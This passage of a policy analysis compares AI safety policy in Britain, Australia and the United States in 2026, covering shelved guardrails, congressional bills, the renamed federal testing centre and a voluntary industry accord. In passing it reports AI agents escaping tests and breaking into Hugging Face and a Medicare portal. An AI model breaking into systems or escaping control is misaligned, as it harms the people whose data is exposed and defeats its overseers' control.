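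The influence of the companies' warnings is the hardest to separate from the rest. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, two days before his statement, and AISI's knowledge of how companies use AI in their own research must come largely from those companies. Amodei had published a second essay on pacing the frontier that month, with principles for legislation that included audits and independent evaluators. On the day Burnham spoke, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. The companies' warnings seem to have alarmed ministers without determining their response. If industry advice had been the main influence, ministers might have been expected to propose a law, since both Anthropic and OpenAI were by then asking for legislation of some kind.

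Britain's dependence on the United States is a more likely reason for the missing law. Jones made the point about access, and Burnham has presented himself as an "honest broker" between governments. Both access and mediation get harder if Parliament gives AISI the power to stop an American company from launching a product. A strong domestic champion would also have had to answer that concern, so the lack of one can't be the whole explanation.

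The lack of a suitable bill made it easier for ministers to do nothing. Labour had promised a moderate law in 2024 but never published it. When the shocks came, the bill before MPs was a ban on superintelligence with criminal penalties, which ministers could reject as too broad. The government had no narrower bill ready that would have required frontier developers to submit models to AISI and report incidents. Germany could return to an old law after Fukushima, but Britain had none because AI safety was quietly demoted during the period when civil servants would have written one.

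### Australia

Australia had done more of that preparation. In September 2024 the Labor government's industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. Developers and users would have had to test systems before deployment, monitor them afterwards, keep records, and make sure people could intervene. The government published a voluntary version at the same time and asked whether to put the mandatory guardrails into existing laws, a new framework law or a single AI act.

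The parties then disagreed mildly. In November 2024, a Senate committee with a Labor chair recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI. The two senators from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, agreed that AI threatened cybersecurity and democratic institutions, but they worried about losing jobs and productivity and opposed classifying every use of AI that affects people at work as high-risk. The Greens, a small party with seats in the Senate, thought the report too weak and wanted stricter rules, so Australia had something closer to a champion than Britain did.

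Labor won the election of May 2025 and Husic lost his place in the ministry. That August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, recommended pausing mandatory guardrails until ministers had looked for gaps in existing law. In December the government's National AI Plan relied on existing law and left the guardrails out. It also provided for an AI safety institute with a budget of just under 30 million Australian dollars. As in Britain, ministers chose an institute over obligations on companies. In May 2026 the Australian institute agreed to share research and testing methods with AISI.

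Australia's retreat is easier to identify than Britain's because Australia shelved a specific proposal. It also better shows how a policy can be demoted when it loses its sponsor. Husic had argued for the guardrails inside the government, and after he left the government, his party could drop them without a public quarrel with the opposition, which had never liked how broad they were.

The shock reached Australia directly in September 2026, with the disclosure that an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. Breese lists the breach with attacks by AI agents on government bodies in the United States and Canada. It was more personal for Australians than the Hugging Face breach, because nearly all of them are enrolled in Medicare and few have heard of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A parliamentary hearing let politicians demand explanations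 but could not itself impose duties on anyone, so Australia will have recovered only if the guardrails return as law.

The guardrails proposed in 2024 might not have prevented the breach. They were written for companies that develop or deploy AI in Australia, whereas the summer's escapes began during an American company's tests of its own models. A law would have to reach developers abroad, perhaps by making safe testing a condition of selling to Australian customers. Reusing the old proposal would save time on definitions and consultation, but ministers could not simply revive it as Merkel did the nuclear phase-out.

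Votes are a smaller obstacle. Since the 2025 election, Labor has been able to pass bills through the Senate with either the Coalition or the Greens. Both options have drawbacks familiar from Australian climate policy. A law passed with the Greens could be strict, but a Coalition that had opposed it would have a reason to campaign for its repeal, as Tony Abbott did with the carbon price. A law passed with the Coalition would be more likely to survive the next change of government, but Coalition senators' objections in 2024 suggest that they would ask for a narrower one.

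## The United States: recovery under partisan conflict

An Australian government can choose which party to bargain with over an AI law, whereas an American president can veto one that both parties support. The United States is an imperfect test of recovery under polarization. Donald Trump opposes new AI rules and many Democrats call them urgent, but many Republicans in Congress disagree with Trump about AI, and most changes to the federal testing centre happened without a vote.

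### Party leaders and their bills

In mid-September, just after the heads of the largest AI companies had called for a slower pace, Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also said the government already had enough power over technology companies. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, took this to mean that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the companies could slow down without help from Congress.

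Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) described ideas ranging from a Senate committee with subpoena power to a ban on superintelligence with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Basu thought that consensus on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year, and probably would be until early 2029, whichever party won Congress.

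Yet several of the most detailed proposals have sponsors from both parties:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat), Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Require outside audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend development in an emergency | Trahan is rewriting it, and Obernolte has not accepted the changes |
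| Senate plan | John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Make developers show that they take reasonable care, and let government auditors test models | Talks stalled in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers keep the ability to shut systems down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order it | In committee |
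| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Make developers give the Department of Energy details of frontier models before deployment | Introduced |

On the day Trump called existing powers sufficient, Thune, the Senate Republican leader, told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without hurting the country in the AI race. His negotiators were considering giving federal courts a role if the government wanted to block a release, and barring states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

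The negotiators disagreed over how far to go. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns. On 29 September Cruz, who chairs the committee, and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. The deadlock did not come from one party refusing to negotiate, although a chairman who wanted to avoid blame might also say he was frustrated.

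Hawley goes further than many Democrats on AI regulation. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a hostile account from a libertarian magazine, says his evaluation bill could lead the government to nationalise a dangerous model. His GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for children, has eight Democratic and four Republican co-sponsors. Reason also observed that Republican bills in Congress tended to regulate the development of models, while Democratic bills tended to target people who misused them. One would expect almost the reverse from the 2021 survey of state legislators, in which Republicans were much less keen on formal regulation.

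Republicans also disagree among themselves. In September Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill requiring developers to build an emergency shutdown into advanced models. Any single senator can block a bill under that procedure, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, did so. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul worried that the rule would cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan study committee instead. Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

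### What voters said in November

In an NBC News exit poll at the midterm elections, 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. That 26-point gap is less than half the partisan gap Gallup found in 2026 on whether global warming poses a serious threat, though the questions are too different for a close comparison.

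The poll measured how important voters considered the subject, so a Republican who wanted more data centres could also have called it crucial. It also combined two subjects that voters may see very differently. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 76 percent of voters in the same poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports large majorities against them.

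Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed local data centres. Asked to explain their answers, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment and 15 percent their quality of life, while only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. Voting against a data centre because of its water use does not indicate a view on testing frontier models.

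Better evidence comes from an October survey in which 66 percent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. National Law Review, which cites the survey, describes this support as broad and bipartisan. Party leaders are therefore further apart than their voters, and AI safety has not yet become a mark of party loyalty the way climate policy has.

In the August survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. If the association lasts, Republican politicians may start to treat complaints about AI as Democratic. In 2026, however, Nazzaro and Frazin report that a growing number of Republicans, including Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, abruptly turned against data centres as the public did. In Michigan, the Republican candidate for the Senate, Mike Rogers, said that Dario Amodei's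 essay had convinced him that development must slow down. Abbott and Rogers both lost, so other Republicans may not conclude that changing sides wins elections.

### The testing centre from Biden to Trump

The Biden administration announced the American AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Leading companies agreed to share information about their models with it, but no law required them to. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name.

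The centre kept much of its work after it was renamed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in the summer of 2026, reported that the centre was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. The centre also had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer judged that nobody was threatening to close the centre but that the administration had sidelined it.

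Most of the visible damage dates from 2026. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reported that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of the company. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

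The second renaming came in the autumn, when CAISI became CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its full name. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), also uses it in a version dated 30 September 2026.

In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a president who wants to hear the testers' findings himself may not want Congress and the public to hear them.

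The administration did sometimes interfere with AI companies. It restricted access to Anthropic's newest models in June, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. But CAISI, the government's testing body, played only a small part in these decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the restrictions, but according to Transformer, the outcome was decided by a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results had little influence on them.

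### CAISSI and AISI compared

Reports differ on how much more funding Britain's AISI has than the American CAISI. The Associated Press says that CAISI gets $10 million a year and AISI about eight times that, while Transformer says that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding.

The two figures differ mainly because Transformer includes a government loan. The Associated Press counts only the money that Congress provides each year, while Transformer adds a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings the American total for 2026 to about $15 million. The two reports roughly agree about the British budget, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and "almost six times" $15 million is a little under $90 million. Neither calculation includes the new money that Burnham announced.

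AISI also had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer, and CAISI has since lost people. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. The companies chose what to publish, so CAISI may have found problems that stayed private. But a testing body also needs a reputation for competence, and CAISI was losing its reputation at about the time it had to stop publishing.

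AISI's staff also have closer ties to senior government figures than their American counterparts do. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Neither country has given its testers legal powers over developers, so the difference in influence comes mostly from whether ministers and officials listen to them.

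### What a Democratic Congress can do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). From January they will choose the committee chairs, decide which hearings to hold and control subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or testify).

Subpoenas could repair some of the damage to CAISI without a new law. A committee could demand the assessments that the administration has kept private since June and question the acting director under oath. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how the centre's mission has changed and how the departures have affected its independence. The administration might refuse, and a court case over the documents could take months. Companies may comply sooner. House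 Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, and from January they can back such requests with subpoenas.

Congress also controls the centre's money. In June, members of the House science committee tried to authorise much more for CAISI in the AI Security and Innovation Act, but a House rule limited them to the $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Democrats will soon run that committee. They could put a larger sum in a spending bill, along with a requirement to publish test results, and Trump would find it harder to veto a bill that keeps the government open. Without that requirement, the money might pay for tests whose results only the White House sees.

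New rules for companies are much harder to enact. Democrats would need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and if every member votes, Democrats will be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Even a budget bill, which avoids the 60-vote rule, needs the president's signature.

Divisions among Democrats may also hinder AI safety policy. Lau and her colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Democrats also differ on what they want. Cantwell wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release, others want to charter AI companies like banks, and some want to stop advanced AI development.

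The surest way past a veto may be to attach a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December Republican and Democratic leaders agreed to include in the annual defence bill three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A year earlier Nvidia, with the White House's support, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure. The chip bills don't make models safer, but they show that Republicans will sometimes regulate the AI industry against the president's earlier wishes. A scandal about Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent helped the bills, and supporters of model testing can't count on similar help.

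### The dispute over state laws

The bills in Congress are hard to pass partly because they would also decide what states may do. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that Trahan and Obernolte's Great American AI Act, the draft that safety groups rejected, would also have written CAISI into law. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, though Roll Call (2026) noted that states could still have regulated how people use AI. An opponent quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* complained that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

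The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, and its sponsors introduced it in the week OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write the rules, receive incident reports and license outside auditors. It sets a 180-day deadline for the first three sets of rules. Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter, cited the breach in a statement Trahan's office published and said such incidents shouldn't be kept secret.

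The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary. As with the consumer bureau, a hostile administration could choose someone who writes weak rules and licenses lenient auditors, and a later administration could replace that person without waiting for Congress.

Since the election, the sponsors' positions have diverged. Trahan's revised version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules and would add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte has not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would also reject federal rules that stopped states from doing more. The Democrats' election win gave them a reason to ask for more, but they will still need Republican votes and Trump's signature. Obernolte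 hopes to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. The version described there would give the testing centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its regular budget.

Lieu wants a vote on his own kill switch bill before then. It would apply only to systems that cost over $100 million to train and earn at least $500 million a year for a company that offers them to others. A company that defied an emergency order to shut one down could pay $20 million a day. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering that breach because it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident.

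State laws remain in force while Congress argues. California's frontier transparency act requires large developers to report critical incidents, New York has its own frontier law, and Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026. National Law Review expects state laws to keep setting the standard for companies, because Democrats are unlikely to let Congress override them. In November, Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments.

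The United States has therefore kept more binding law on frontier AI than Britain, though the federal government did not write it. But states can't easily replace CAISI. A state can fine a company for hiding an incident, but it has no team like Christiano's to test a model's capabilities before release.

### The voluntary accord

Trump responded to the incidents by signing a voluntary accord with six companies on 29 September. It covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November his administration had not explained how it would check that the companies kept their promises.

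Officials met the signatories of the AI accord on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the results. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January minimum internal standards should be in place, and each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

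These commitments overlap with the FRONTIER Act, which also relies on outside auditors. Under the act, however, the government would license the auditors and could punish a company that refused to comply. Under the accord, a company that misses a deadline risks bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger. That anger can harm a company, as Anthropic has found, but nobody can predict when a company will face it, so it is a poor substitute for a rule.

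The accord could still help a later recovery. If every large developer has an auditor and a working incident process by 2029, a law that made both compulsory would require few changes from them. Labor strengthened Australia's weak emissions scheme in much the same way. But in the meantime, the accord may weaken the case for a law, because opponents can say that the companies are already doing what the bill would require.

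### What having a champion has achieved

By the autumn of 2026, the Democrats had more or less become champions of AI safety. Many of their candidates campaigned against data centres, several incoming members had plans to regulate AI companies, and Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a priority.

They have helped keep the subject in the news. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that political funds backing the AI industry struggled to turn their spending into victories. That fits Leicht's expectation that money would achieve less on issues voters cared about. But the companies' own incidents drew much of the attention to safety, and electricity bills caused much of the anger over data centres, so a quieter opposition party might have won many of the same seats.

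Party conflict did less to produce the drafted bills. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Trahan, a Democrat, and Obernolte, a Republican, had already worked together on a text that they could adapt and introduce within days. This gave the United States an advantage over Britain, where ministers had no narrow bill ready. In November, House members from both parties set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to brief Congress quickly when an AI system fails. Its chairs are two Democrats and Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill.

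The clearest benefit of having a champion is that policy can recover through elections. The Democrats' victory gave them subpoena power and control of spending bills less than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, though they can't use either until January. The rest of the recovery is slow, because a president who supports safety rules can't take office before 20 January 2029, about 33 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. By comparison, Burnham put money and his own authority behind British AI safety in under eight months.

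Despite these gains, the federal testing centre is weaker than it was before the shocks. So far, the champion has done more to improve the prospects for recovery than to strengthen the centre itself.

### Polarization, the president or Anthropic

The centre's losses, examined one at a time, seem to have mixed causes. This matters because the decline would count heavily against a partisan fight over AI safety if polarization caused it.

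Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, while Biden was president, so neither polarization nor Trump can explain why its budget started so far below AISI's. Congress also failed to establish the institute in law. The small budget and lack of a legal basis are closer to the neglect of a quiet demotion than to partisan conflict, and they left the institute vulnerable to the next administration.

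The first renaming looks more like party politics. It followed Vance's speech in Paris and NIST's instruction to its partners to drop "AI safety", and many other Republican officials might have made the same change. The second renaming reflects one man's preference in wording. Burns's removal had at least something to do with Anthropic, and a different president might have kept him. The administration has not said publicly why publication stopped, so nobody outside it can say which explanation fits.

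The events of June are the best evidence that the president mattered more than his party. That month, the administration stopped CAISI's reports while a Republican-controlled House committee worked on a bill to write the centre into law and double its regular budget. A party that had turned against AI safety would be unlikely to work on such a bill. Thune, Hawley and Obernolte have all supported rules that Trump rejects.

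But Trump's preferences are connected to partisanship. Republican legislators who disagree with him about AI have seldom pressed their disagreement, and a president from a less polarized party might have had to bargain with them. Republican voters also take cues from his position. If he keeps calling the danger a hoax for two more years while Democrats hold hearings about it, his personal preference could become a party position that outlasts him.

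On the present evidence, polarization explains more of the deadlock in Congress than of the damage to CAISSI. Every bill faces Trump's veto threat, and the parties also disagree about whether states may go further. CAISSI suffered mainly because the White House could change its leaders, name and publications at will. A statute could have required the centre to publish, though it would not have protected the centre's budget or made the president listen to its staff.

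The new Congress will show more clearly how far the Republican Party shares Trump's view. Houchin and Moran backed safety bills when their party controlled the House. They may find it harder to support similar bills under a Democratic Speaker, because passing one would give Democrats a victory.
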